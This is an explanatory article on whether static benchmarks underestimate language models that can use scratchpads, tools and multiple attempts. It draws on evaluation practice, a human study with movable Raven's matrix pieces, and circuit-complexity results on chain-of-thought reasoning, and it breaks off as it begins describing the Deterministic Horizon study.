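# Whether static benchmarks underestimate AI systems that use scratchpads and tools

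## What does a static benchmark withhold from the system it tests?

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a marking rule, used to measure what an AI system can do and compare it with others. Many of the best-known benchmarks for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, work like a written exam. A benchmark is static when its questions are fixed, the tester asks each one once and marks a single answer, and the system has nothing to act on or revise. Two examples are MMLU, a collection of questions on academic and professional subjects, and HumanEval, in which a model writes short programs from descriptions. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, says researchers value both because the tests are standardised, anyone can repeat them, and the scores are easy to compare across models.

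The same models now do much of their work under other conditions. An assistant that reconciles accounts may write notes, run a short program, look up an exchange rate and redo a column that does not add up before it returns anything to the user. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), which proposes a different kind of test, makes the common complaint that static data sets reflect such use poorly. Critics often add that static scores are too low. Whether they are right depends on what the tester withheld and what the score is meant to represent.

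### From question to answer

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a question, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until a stop signal appears. At every step the model draws on its parameters, which are numbers set during training, and on its context window, which is the text it can take in at one time, including its own output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a function, f(p) → a, that takes a prompt p and returns an answer a. The function has no memory, so nothing carries over from one call to the next unless the next prompt includes it.

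Their textbook mentions dividing 12345 by 42 as a calculation that people can explain correctly and still get wrong. The answer is 293, remainder 39. In long division, the final digit of 293 depends on a remainder of 16 from the step before, which doesn't appear in the answer. A model that divides this way has to carry the 16 through its internal computation, unless the tester lets it write the 16 down and read it back. Writing it down is an example of offloading, which means moving memory or intermediate steps out of a person's head, or out of a model's internal computation, into something the test taker can read back or run.

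Room to write is one thing a tester can grant or withhold. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, consists of the steps a model writes before its answer. A scratchpad is any space where a system can write intermediate work and read it back, whether in the context window or in a file.

A tester can also withhold tools, meaning programs that the model can call during a task. With a Python interpreter, the division takes one line of code, and the model only has to set it up correctly. Under the usual arrangement, which HumanEval follows, the tester runs the model's program to grade it, but the model can't run the program before submitting it, as nearly any human programmer would. A search engine lets the model look up facts. Without one, a question about last month's prices or an obscure statute tests whether the answer was in the training data.

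Longer tasks take many calls to the model, and each call starts afresh, so the harness has to carry information from one call to the next. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around a model that controls which tools it has, what it remembers and how its calls are sequenced. Van Duijn and colleagues summarise this as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where LLM stands for large language model. Two harness settings are important in what follows. Retained reasoning keeps the model's written reasoning from one step of a task to the next, so that a plan made at step three is still available at step thirty. Compaction summarises older parts of a long run so that they still fit in the context window, but it may drop a detail that turns out to matter.

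A static benchmark also withholds a second attempt, which can draw on different kinds of feedback. A model can check a division by multiplying the quotient by the divisor and adding the remainder, run a program and read the error message, or learn from the examiner whether its answer was right. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses one condition in which the model is told only that its answer is saved and another in which it learns whether the answer is correct. The examiner's verdict gives the model new information about the problem that it could not get from taking notes. Some ordinary work provides such verdicts, as when a program passes or fails its tests, but much of it does not.

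Static benchmarks differ in what they withhold. A tester can ask a fixed question but allow pages of reasoning before the single answer, and even allow search. A test with a fixed list of tasks is also not necessarily static. Asuka-Bench, described in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of benchmark design, has 50 unchanging web-development tasks but lets the system revise each page after feedback from a browser. Readers can therefore learn little about the conditions of a run from the benchmark's name. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) go further in *Frontier Lag*, arguing that a claim about a model's capabilities that omits the test settings is a claim about a testing configuration.

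### Interaction as help and as an extra burden

In an interactive test, the test taker acts, sees what changes, and acts again before being scored. The word "interactive" covers two kinds of test, one that raises scores and one that lowers them, and much confusion about static tests comes from treating the two as the same.

Sometimes the test-taker has the whole problem from the start, and interaction provides a way to work on it. One version of Raven's matrices, the pattern-completion puzzles used in intelligence tests, lets people drag pieces into place and look at the result. Similarly, browser feedback in Asuka-Bench helps the system find faults in a page it has already built. A test-taker that has no use for such help can usually ignore it, so this kind of interaction tends to raise scores.

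In other tests, the system starts without the information it needs and has to find it. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026) concerns medical diagnosis, where the static version of a case gives the model all the evidence and the interactive version requires the model to gather it in a consultation. A model can reason well from a complete file and still fail to ask about the one symptom that matters. When interaction adds a demand like this, it tends to lower scores, so the static version overestimates the system.

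*InteractiveWorld* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that follow a scene from a first-person view, shows what interaction adds by converting its interactive tasks into static ones with the same goals and scenes. In one static item, the model sees every frame before it is asked for a total. In another, it receives the clean-up guide, the broken glass and the nearby tools together and is asked for a complete plan. In a third, it is asked whether the assistant should interrupt, so it doesn't have to do the harder task of noticing, unprompted, when to interrupt.

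Many tests combine exploration with note-taking. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like environments, the system must discover the rules by playing, and the harness may or may not preserve its notes. Attributing the difference between a score on such a test and a score on a static quiz to "interaction" doesn't show how much the exploring lowered the score and how much the notes raised it. A fair comparison keeps the problem and the information the same and varies only the means of working on it.

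### Measuring the gap

The gap is a system's score with offloading allowed minus its score on the same items without offloading. A model that answers 60 per cent of a set of problems correctly without a Python interpreter and 75 per cent with one has a gap of 15 percentage points.

Gains in percentage points are easy to understand but misleading near the top of the scale. A system that already scores 94 per cent can gain at most six points, however good its scratchpad and tools, while one that scores 50 can gain up to fifty. Points also differ in value. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, observes that moving from 95 to 100 per cent reliability can be worth far more than moving from 40 to 45, because a user who never has to check the output can work differently.

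One common remedy is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of success. The logit is 0 at 50 per cent, about 0.040 at 51 per cent, 2.752 at 94 per cent and 2.944 at 95 per cent. METR describes another scale, −log10(1 − p), which counts the "nines" of reliability, so 99 per cent scores 2 and 99.9 per cent scores 3.

| Change in score | Points gained | Share of errors removed | Gain in logits | Gain in "nines" |
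|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 51 per cent | 1 | 1 in 50 | 0.040 | 0.009 |
| 94 to 95 per cent | 1 | 1 in 6 | 0.193 | 0.079 |

The same one-point difference is nearly five times as large in logits at the upper end, and nine times as large in nines. The choice of scale can therefore reverse the ranking of two gains. Suppose a tool lifts one model from 50 to 70 per cent and another from 90 to 97. The first gain is almost three times the second in points (20 against 7) but smaller in logits (0.85 against 1.28).

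No scale is correct for every purpose. Points suit a reader who wants to know how many more tasks out of a hundred will get done. The logit treats the two ends of the range alike, so a rise from 5 to 6 per cent counts as much as one from 94 to 95, whereas the nines scale depends only on the errors that remain. Both of these scales magnify noise near the top. On a test of a hundred questions, a lucky guess or an error in the answer key always moves the score by one point, but it shifts the logit about five times as far near 95 per cent as near 50. Large logit gains among very high scores are therefore reliable only if the test has many questions.

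### Too low compared with what?

A claim that a test underestimates a system compares its score with some other quantity, and people who argue about static benchmarks often have different quantities in mind. *Position* (2025), which calls for a theory of capability behind AI evaluations, traces many of their failures to evaluators treating scores as measurements of capability without specifying what capability means. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes one philosophical definition from Harding and Sharadin, under which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". That helps, but it doesn't specify what equipment the system may use when it tries. If a model reliably fails at long division without writing out steps but reliably succeeds with an interpreter, whether it has the capability depends on whether using the interpreter counts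 as part of trying.

The narrowest target for a benchmark is unaided performance, meaning what the model does with only the question and its own parameters. Researchers who study a model's internal computation want to know this, and a static test that forbids scratchpads and tools measures it directly. The score can still be too low because of a mistake, such as software that cuts off the end of the instructions, but forbidding tools does not by itself make it too low.

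Most users care about equipped performance, meaning what the system does with its usual tools, harness and budget. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government-backed evaluators, advises testing under conditions close to those of use when evaluators want results to carry over to practice. A static score will probably understate equipped performance if the product comes with search and code execution and the test had neither. It may overstate equipped performance if the tester ran the model at full effort and most people use it on a quick setting. According to *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, to match the vast majority of usage, and its capability tests at maximum effort.

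The broadest target for an evaluation is the best performance anyone could get out of the system. Evaluators try to approach it by improving the prompts, tools, harness and budget, a process they call elicitation. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists typical methods, including prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several candidate answers, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. How much effort to put in is a matter of judgement. METR (2024) advises evaluators to aim for the capabilities that a plausible amount of further work, including some additional training, would bring within reach. A company worried about a determined attacker has to assume more effort than one that wants to know how customers will fare.

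### Why a failure gives only a lower bound

A failed test settles little about a system's best attainable performance, which is the highest score it could get with any combination of prompt, tools, harness and budget. A tester tries one combination, or a few dozen, so the measured score is, apart from chance variation, no higher than that maximum. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a success establishes that the system can do the task, but a failure does not establish that it cannot. Its reasoning is that evaluators have no principled method for telling whether they have elicited the best performance, and that a new harness or a little more training might turn the failure into a success. OpenAI describes its maximum-effort runs as a way to get an upper bound, but by this argument their scores, though high, are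 still lower bounds on the best attainable performance.

Most plainly, a static benchmark withholds budget. McFadyen and colleagues liken a test with few tokens and a single submission to examining a human expert under severe time pressure, since a system may fail only because its allowance ran out. METR accordingly treats a score as a function of expenditure. A single number describes that curve well enough if it flattens early, but if it is still rising where the tester stopped, the number mostly reflects the tester's choice of stopping point. AISI's *More compute, more capability* objects to single scores because they hide that choice.

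The argument assumes that successes are genuine. A model that has memorised the answer, or found it online during the test, provides a lower bound only on recall or search. Failures can also be useful evidence. Barnett and Thiergart say only that a failure is not strong evidence on its own, and it becomes stronger as more effort goes into getting the model to succeed. METR's guidelines distinguish "spurious" failures, such as a model submitting unchecked work with plenty of budget left, from "real" ones with no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. If several teams have fixed the spurious failures and cannot fix the rest, it is reasonable to suspect a true limit. But a benchmark can suggest an upper limit only if models fail some of it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) says that for a time people could point to low scores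 on hard benchmarks as practical upper bounds, but that this is breaking down as models succeed at nearly everything in the tests.

Static benchmarks therefore underestimate a system's best attainable performance almost by definition, and the only interesting question there is by how much. Whether they underestimate its performance with scratchpads and tools is an empirical question, and the answer could be no. The questions to settle are how large the gap is when the same system attempts the same problems with and without each kind of aid, on which tasks the gap appears or disappears, and whether it is regular enough to predict the aided score from the static score alone.

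## What changed when people could rearrange the pieces of Raven's matrices?

People also offload thinking onto their surroundings, for example by jotting down a carried digit or shuffling Scrabble tiles, but ordinary intelligence tests don't allow this. In *Intelligent Problem-Solvers Externalize Cognitive Operations* (2019), Bocanegra, Poletiek and colleagues gave students a version of Raven's matrices with movable pieces and found that it predicted exam grades better than the usual version did. This is the closest human parallel to the complaint that static benchmarks underestimate AI systems, but it supports a narrower claim, because a test can predict grades better without anyone scoring higher on it.

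### One puzzle in two forms

Raven's matrices measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems with little help from learned skills or knowledge. Each item shows a three-by-three grid of abstract figures with one missing, and the test-taker picks the missing figure from a set of alternatives.

Suppose every row of a matrix contains a circle, a square and a triangle. The figures have one stripe in the first column, two in the second and three in the third. The top row is white, the middle row grey and the bottom row black. If the last cell is empty and the bottom row already has a circle and a triangle, the answer is a black square with three stripes. Each rule is easy on its own, but it is hard to notice that there are three of them and to keep "square" in mind while checking the stripes and the shading.

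Bocanegra and colleagues gave students 11 items from Raven's Standard and Advanced sets in order of increasing difficulty, with four minutes for each. They randomly assigned students to one of two versions. In the static version, students looked at the array and chose the missing figure from eight alternatives. In the click-and-drag version, they first used the mouse to sort the eight given figures into the grid, leaving one of the bottom three positions empty, and then chose the missing figure from the eight alternatives.

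The click-and-drag version gave students a workspace, but it also placed an extra demand on them. A static grid already shows where each figure belongs, whereas these students had to find an arrangement that made sense.

### Which version predicted exam grades better

The researchers compared each student's test accuracy with their average grade in first-year psychology courses that called for abstract and logical reasoning, such as research methods and statistics. Experiment 1a tested 211 students at Leiden University, and Experiment 1b repeated the comparison with 284 students at Erasmus University Rotterdam. The table gives the correlation between accuracy and grades, which is 0 when the two have no straight-line relationship and 1 when one predicts the other perfectly.

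| Experiment | Students | Click-and-drag | Static | P value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 211 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.035 |
| 1b | 284 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.054 |
| Both pooled | 495 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.002 |

In the pooled data, a straight-line prediction from the click-and-drag version accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in grades, compared with about 3 per cent for the static version. These percentages are the squares of the correlations. Scientific American's *Interactive IQ Test May Better Predict Real-World Achievement* gives a smaller difference, "more than twice as well", which matches the ratio of the correlations themselves. Neither ratio is precise, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.32 to 0.53 for the click-and-drag correlation and from 0.06 to 0.30 for the static one.

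To test whether two correlations differ, the researchers used Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)). The standard error of z depends only on the number of people. In experiment 1a, the correlations of 0.46 and 0.20 become 0.50 and 0.20, which differ by about 0.29 before rounding. With 103 and 108 students in the two groups, the standard error of that difference is 0.14, so the difference is about 2.1 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in thirty.

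In experiment 1b the same calculation gave P = 0.054, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. A second analysis, which tested whether grades rose more steeply with accuracy in one version than in the other, gave P = 0.019. Bocanegra and colleagues call the result a partial replication and say that a larger study is needed to establish the advantage. The two experiments gave similar estimates of the advantage, 0.26 and 0.21, from different students at different universities, which is more informative than the small difference between 0.054 and 0.05. The pooled result looks much stronger, but it isn't a third piece of evidence because it includes the data that first suggested the effect.

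### Bursts of moves and pauses

The correlations don't show what students were doing with the pieces. In experiment 2, the researchers recorded the timing of every mouse action as 70 new Leiden students took the click-and-drag version.

They reasoned that a student who thinks with the pieces will work in cycles: try an arrangement, look at it, form a new idea and rearrange. Moves should then come in bursts separated by pauses. If the moves are unrelated to the thinking, they should come at a fairly steady average rate, and the pauses between them should follow an exponential distribution, in which longer pauses are increasingly rare.

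To tell the two patterns apart, the researchers fitted a gamma distribution to the pauses:

P(t) = t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) · θ^k)

Here t is the length of a pause, θ sets the time scale, and k sets the shape. The constant Γ(k), the gamma function at k, makes the total probability equal 1. The average pause is kθ. When k = 1, the formula reduces to the exponential distribution. When k is below 1, very short and very long pauses both become more common, a pattern typical of bursts.

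The students' pauses gave k = 0.25 and θ = 20 seconds. With those values, about 52 per cent of pauses last less than a second and about 3 per cent last more than thirty seconds. An exponential distribution with the same five-second average would put 18 per cent of pauses under a second and 0.25 per cent over thirty seconds. The researchers also simulated two artificial problem-solvers. The pauses gave k = 0.34 for the one that switched between thinking and acting on the screen, and k = 1 for the one that acted without switching.

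Students who solved more items had burstier timing. Higher accuracy went with a lower k (standardised coefficient −0.44) and a higher θ (0.46), while the number of moves and the total time spent had almost no relationship with accuracy (−0.06 and 0.11). A strong and a weak student might therefore make the same number of moves in the same time, with the strong student's moves more tightly clustered. This complicates a university summary of the work, *Solving problems in your head and in the world* (2019), according to which students did better the more they used their environment, because accuracy was more closely related to the rhythm of their moves than to the number.

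Bocanegra and colleagues take the rhythm as a sign that external operations helped students reason. The data fit that reading, but a student who works out the whole pattern by eye and then quickly drags eight figures into place will also produce a long pause followed by a burst. Everyone had to sort the figures before answering, so some bursts may have been students carrying out a solution they had already found. Experiment 2 had no static group, and the researchers didn't manipulate the timing, so it can't show whether good rhythm produces correct answers or good reasoners pause more usefully.

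### Moving a piece in order to think

The researchers borrow a distinction from a study of a video game to explain why a test with movable pieces might predict grades better. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, separate pragmatic actions, which bring a person physically closer to a goal, from epistemic actions, which mainly make thinking easier by reducing the memory, steps or chance of error involved in a mental computation. One of their examples is putting a key in a shoe to avoid forgetting it.

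Kirsh and Maglio's evidence came from Tetris, in which players turn and shift falling shapes to fill rows. If players worked out where a shape should go before touching it, a shape with four orientations would need 1.5 turns on average. Players turned it more often than that, and sometimes started before they could have chosen a place for it. Kirsh and Maglio argue that the extra turns save mental effort. A key press can turn a shape by 90 degrees in about a tenth of a second, while they estimate that imagining the same turn takes 0.8 to 1.2 seconds. The estimate comes from a pilot test of three players, but even if it is much too high, the key press would still be faster.

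Moving Raven figures could work in a similar way. A student who puts all the one-stripe figures in the first column no longer has to keep track of stripes and can look for a pattern in the shapes. Bocanegra and colleagues suggest that studying uses the same skill, since students solve complex problems in settings full of information they can rearrange, and that the click-and-drag test measures this skill while the static test can't. This explanation for the higher correlation is a hypothesis, since the study didn't measure how students rearranged material in their coursework.

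Better performers also don't seem to always use more epistemic actions. Maglio and Kirsh, in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, found that the share of moves Tetris players later undid rose as they improved. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, tested a much wider range of ability, 59 players whose best qualifying scores ran from 867 to 236,305, and found that such actions became rarer among experts. Under their two loosest definitions, the actions first increased with skill and then declined. They had expected a decline because practice makes mental operations faster, so external actions save less time. If they are right, the benefit from offloading a step depends on how well the person can already do it mentally.

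### Splitting the problem into parts

Another explanation is that moving pieces helps people divide a problem into parts. In *Complexity and compositionality in fluid intelligence*, Duncan, Chylinski and colleagues (2017) propose that the critical function in fluid intelligence is splitting a complex whole into simple parts that a person can attend to one at a time. They asked people to draw the missing figure in a blank box instead of choosing it from a list. A person could draw the outline, then turn to the next feature without having to keep the outline in mind. Bocanegra and colleagues report that scores on the modified problems correlated 0.53 with a separate intelligence test, compared with 0.41 for conventional matrix problems. The click-and-drag study also found an improvement, but it was larger and concerned the correlation with grades instead of another intelligence test.

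Bocanegra and colleagues accept that splitting a problem into parts matters, and they think their students did this by moving figures. They add that rearranging the figures can also reveal patterns a person did not plan to create.

A third possibility is that the click-and-drag version predicts grades better partly because it makes it harder to solve puzzles by elimination. *Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood* (O'Brien, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) describes two strategies for such puzzles. Solvers can work out what the missing figure must look like and then search for it, or they can compare the alternatives with the grid and eliminate those that don't fit. Children who construct the answer first do better. Students using the click-and-drag version have to sort the figures into a pattern before choosing, which leaves less scope for elimination. A third group of students,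 free to move figures that started in their correct places, would have helped to separate this effect from offloading, but the click-and-drag study had no such group.

### Predicting better and scoring higher

The correlation between test scores and grades depends on how people rank and how far apart they are, not on how high they score. Suppose four students with grades of 5, 6, 7 and 8 score 60, 50, 70 and 60 per cent on a static test. The average score is 60 and the correlation with grades is 0.32. If they score 45, 55, 65 and 75 on an interactive version, the average is still 60 but the correlation is 1. If the interactive version instead adds 20 points to every static score, the average rises to 80 and the correlation stays at 0.32. The first change makes the test a better predictor of grades, but only the second means that the static test scored people too low.

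The gap, meaning the extra points earned when offloading is allowed, concerns the second kind of change. Bocanegra and colleagues analysed accuracy in both versions, but the main text of their article reports correlations and regressions and gives no average accuracy for either group. They conclude that the new version may be a better predictor, and they don't say that it raises scores.

The static test's weaker correlation with grades is unlikely to be due to most students scoring near the top. That would have weakened the correlation by leaving little variation in test scores, but the regression results suggest that scores varied about as much in both groups. Dividing a regression slope by the correlation gives the standard deviation of grades divided by that of accuracy. In the pooled data, this ratio is about 6.4 in both groups (2.77 / 0.43 and 1.16 / 0.18). Random assignment should have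 made grades about equally spread in the two groups, so the test scores were about equally spread too. The average test scores could still have been quite different.

Even a difference in averages would be hard to interpret, because students with movable figures had a workspace but also had to find the arrangement themselves. If they had scored the same as the static group, the workspace might have been useless, or it might have helped just enough to make up for the extra work.

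Other experiments show that changing the format of such puzzles can raise scores, though the reason isn't always offloading. Duncan and colleagues also gave people a version that was already split up, with a separate small grid for each feature of the problem. People with low fluid intelligence did greatly better on it. They still did poorly on the undivided version, even though drawing the answer piece by piece removed much of the load on memory. Recording partial answers was of limited use to people who didn't see how to split the problem.

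O'Brien and colleagues repeated the comparison with 115 children aged six to ten, each of whom drew answers to ten undivided problems and ten divided ones. The children also did better on the divided problems. Children with lower fluid intelligence gained no more than the others, unlike in the adult study, and younger children gained no more than older ones. This difference between adults and children is a reason for caution about any simple rule for converting between scores on undivided and divided problems.

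Providing movable pieces doesn't guarantee that people will use them. In *The modulating role of sources of difficulty in interactive matchstick algebra*, Spiridonov, Erofeeva and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat an earlier finding that people solve matchstick puzzles more often when they can handle the sticks. Each puzzle is a false equation in Roman numerals that the solver must make true by moving one stick. For example, III = V + III becomes III = VI − III when the upright of the plus sign moves next to the V. The experimenters told participants that they could succeed only by moving the sticks with their hands, and reminded them every 90 seconds. In the first experiment, the median participant still made no move before the final one on three of the four puzzles. The obstacle was often a mistaken assumption about the rules, such as the belief that an operator must stay as it is. A further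 analysis found that moving sticks interfered with dropping such assumptions and did not help people break numerals apart.

### From students to AI programs

The click-and-drag result comes from testing psychology undergraduates, mostly women, at two Dutch universities on 11 selected Raven items. Bocanegra and colleagues say further research must establish whether it holds for the general population and for other items. The study tested no AI systems, so it applies to them only by analogy.

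The researchers write that people rely heavily on putting partial solutions into the world and looking at them again, while existing AI programs "never proceed by printing out intermediate results" to re-inspect them. In Leiden Psychology Blog's *An intelligent mind is an experimenting mind*, Fenna Poletiek, one of the four researchers, asked whether computers would ever solve a Raven item by tentatively moving a figure to see what happened, and suggested that the ability might belong to living brains. The researchers' description fit most AI programs in 2019, but language models now routinely write out intermediate steps and read them back, including on matrix puzzles.

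The benefit is also easier to test for in models than in people. A person who has solved a Raven item can't come to it fresh again, so Bocanegra and colleagues had to give their two versions to different students and compare the groups. A model that keeps no memory between runs can attempt the same item with and without a scratchpad.

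## Why does writing down steps extend what a model can do, and by how much?

Scratchpads help language models because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, however hard the question is. If it must answer immediately and the problem needs more sequential steps than fit in that computation, it has to guess. Writing the steps down lets it spread them over several tokens.

### One pass for each token

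Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. A transformer with 80 layers can do a lot of work in parallel within each layer, but at most 80 layers' worth of work in sequence before it must choose the next token.

Suppose a ball is under the first of five cups, and someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then those in 3 and 4, then those in 4 and 2. The ball moves to position 3, then 4, then 2. Anyone following it needs to know where it is after each swap to work out the effect of the next. A model can probably follow three swaps without writing anything down, but following three thousand one at a time takes more sequential steps than the model has layers.

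If the model writes the ball's position, "3", after the first swap, the software runs the model again on the longer text, and the new pass starts with that position available. Each written token adds another pass through all the layers and stores a result that later passes can read. An 80-layer model that writes 100 tokens before it answers goes through 101 passes, or 8,080 layers in sequence instead of 80.

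Some models add sequential steps internally. Sebastian Raschka's 2026 article on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra describes looped transformers, which send text through the same layers more than once before producing a token. A small model called Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, which makes it as deep as a 44-layer model. This allows more sequential steps per token, but Nanbeige's limit per token is still the same for every question.

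Writing down steps could help a model by adding computation, storing results, or both. Researchers can separate the two effects with filler tokens, such as a row of dots, which give the model more positions to compute over but record nothing useful. According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it on common question-answering and maths benchmarks.

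GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, gains from filler on some tests. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which covers the model's performance without written reasoning, describes a test that added the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on after each question. Ten such numbers raised accuracy on competition maths by 2.1 percentage points, and 500 raised it by 12.4 points, from 77.1 per cent. The model reads the whole prompt in one pass, so the filler allowed more parallel computation but added no sequential layers. On a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming, however, ten filler tokens lowered accuracy by 14 points. Even a model's score without written reasoning therefore depends on details of the prompt unrelated to the question.

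### What the theorems prove, and what they assume

Computer scientists make the argument about sequence precise by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A problem belongs to the class AC⁰ if circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve it at a fixed depth, where depth is the number of gates a signal passes through in sequence. The number of gates may grow with the input length n, but no faster than a polynomial such as n² or n³. The larger class TC⁰ also allows gates that output the majority value of their inputs. In both classes, circuits for longer inputs can have more gates but not more sequential steps.

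In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision (such as the 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic of real models) can solve only problems in AC⁰ if it answers directly. If it first writes T tokens, it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can compute. If the number of tokens grows only as the logarithm of the input length, the transformer can still solve only problems in AC⁰. If the number grows in proportion to the input length, the transformer can track the order of five shuffled items, a fuller version of the cups problem. That problem is outside AC⁰, and most theorists believe it is outside TC⁰ too.

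In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove that transformers with a particular arrangement of layers and a polynomial number of written steps can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. They assume that the transformer's numerical precision grows only as the logarithm of the input length. Earlier work had proved that standard transformers that answer immediately can't determine whether two points in a network are connected. Proofs that written steps extend what transformers can do usually make the transformer imitate a simple computer. The written tokens record the computer's state and memory, and the transformer carries out one step of the computation at a time (*On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, 2026).

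These theorems are about growth, so they don't give a length at which a particular model will fail. They also allow shortcuts. The swaps in the cups problem can be combined in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, so a thousand swaps take only ten rounds. If each round needs a few layers, an 80-layer model could in principle follow the ball without writing anything.

Training doesn't necessarily find such shortcuts. The theorems concern what a transformer could do with ideal parameters, and trained models often need written steps where the theory doesn't require them. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, cite evidence that transformers need scratchpads even for multiplication and parity (deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s), both of which are in TC⁰. In Li and colleagues' experiments, transformers that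 answered directly needed many layers to solve three problems thought to be serial, or couldn't solve them at all. With written steps, they succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

### When the notes outgrow the context window

The results on written steps rely on a transformer's ability to reread everything it has written. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) studies state space models, which keep a fixed-size summary of the text instead of the text itself, so long outputs take less computation. The paper proves that such a model must fail on sufficiently large problems of certain kinds, even with unlimited written reasoning. The model's answer depends on the state of its memory, and a fixed-size memory has too few states to produce every possible answer once the problems are large enough. Addition is an example, since each extra digit multiplies the number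 of possible sums by about ten.

The theorem also covers transformers that can look back only over a fixed number of recent tokens. In both cases, the solution was to let the model read and write an external memory as it worked. Malach and colleagues trained a state space model on additions of up to five digits, and it could then add 1,000-digit numbers. The theory behind this result assumes training examples that are made for the task and include the memory commands. The researchers also prove that a single tool call before the answer doesn't remove the limit.

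A system that keeps notes outside its context window has to find them again. *The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) treats the context window as a page and counts how many pages a model must read to find one item. Without any information about where items are, the model has to read the pages one after another, which takes (N + 1)/2 reads on average and N at worst for N pages. With an index in which every page points to b others, it takes at most log_b N reads, rounded up, plus one for the page itself. For a million pages and b = 100, reading page by page takes about 500,000 reads on average, while the indexed search takes at most four.

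The difference compounds if the system looks up an old note and writes a new one at every step. After 1,000 steps, a system that started with no notes will have needed up to 500,500 reads without an index, but no more than 3,000 with one. The theorem assumes that the index already exists, that keeping it up to date takes little work, and that lookups are exact. It concerns the work of finding information, so it bears on accuracy only when the system reaches a limit on that work, which can easily happen in a long task with a token limit.

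Mainen tested the idea with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on random number-and-word pairs stored ten to a page. With 500 pairs, the typical search took 21 page reads and 25,005 tokens without an index, compared with one page read and 1,832 tokens with one. Accuracy was 94 per cent either way. It fell to 58 per cent when Mainen scrambled the index, which shows that the model was following it. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, could search sorted pages efficiently without an index, but it still needed five reads for 500 pairs. The set-up was artificial, because 500 such short pairs would easily fit into one prompt.

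An index also didn't help when the model tried to answer from memory. Mainen repeated the test with encyclopedia facts and a two-level index. At 200 entries, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was only 27 per cent. In 22 of 30 runs, it used up its budget producing answers from memory instead of reading the pages.

### Errors multiply along the way

Writing down steps lets a model attempt long calculations, but the answer is right only if every step is right. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and the model never corrects a mistake, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ.

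| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 per cent | 82 per cent | 13 per cent | almost 0 | 34 |
| 99.9 per cent | 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 37 per cent | 693 |
| 99.99 per cent | 99.9 per cent | 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 6,931 |

A model that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time will almost always solve a ten-step problem but usually fail a thousand-step one. A test made up of short problems would show little difference between that model and one that makes a tenth as many errors per step.

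When a model writes a program instead of writing out the steps itself, the risk is that the program is wrong. An interpreter runs a correct program as reliably for a thousand steps as for ten, so this risk doesn't grow with the number of steps. Suppose a model writes a correct program nine times out of ten and gets each written step right 99.9 per cent of the time. Writing out the steps is then more reliable for calculations of up to about 105 steps. Beyond that, the program is more reliable, and its advantage grows with the length of the calculation.

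The formula underestimates the chance of success for a model that checks its work. Raschka describes a model looking for two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. It tries 5 and 5, notices that the product is 25, and then tries 3 and 7. If a model with 99.9 per cent accuracy per step corrects nine in ten of its errors, its accuracy rises to 99.99 per cent, and its chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent. The formula can also overestimate the chance of success, because errors may become more frequent as the text gets longer.

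### The Deterministic Horizon

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured how quickly accuracy falls in practice. Their main test asks a model to turn one ordering of 8, 12 or 16 items into another by swapping neighbours. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, and ranges from 1 to 60. An answer counts as correct only if applying the model's swaps produces the target ordering exactly. They tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 5,000 puzzles for each model and condition.

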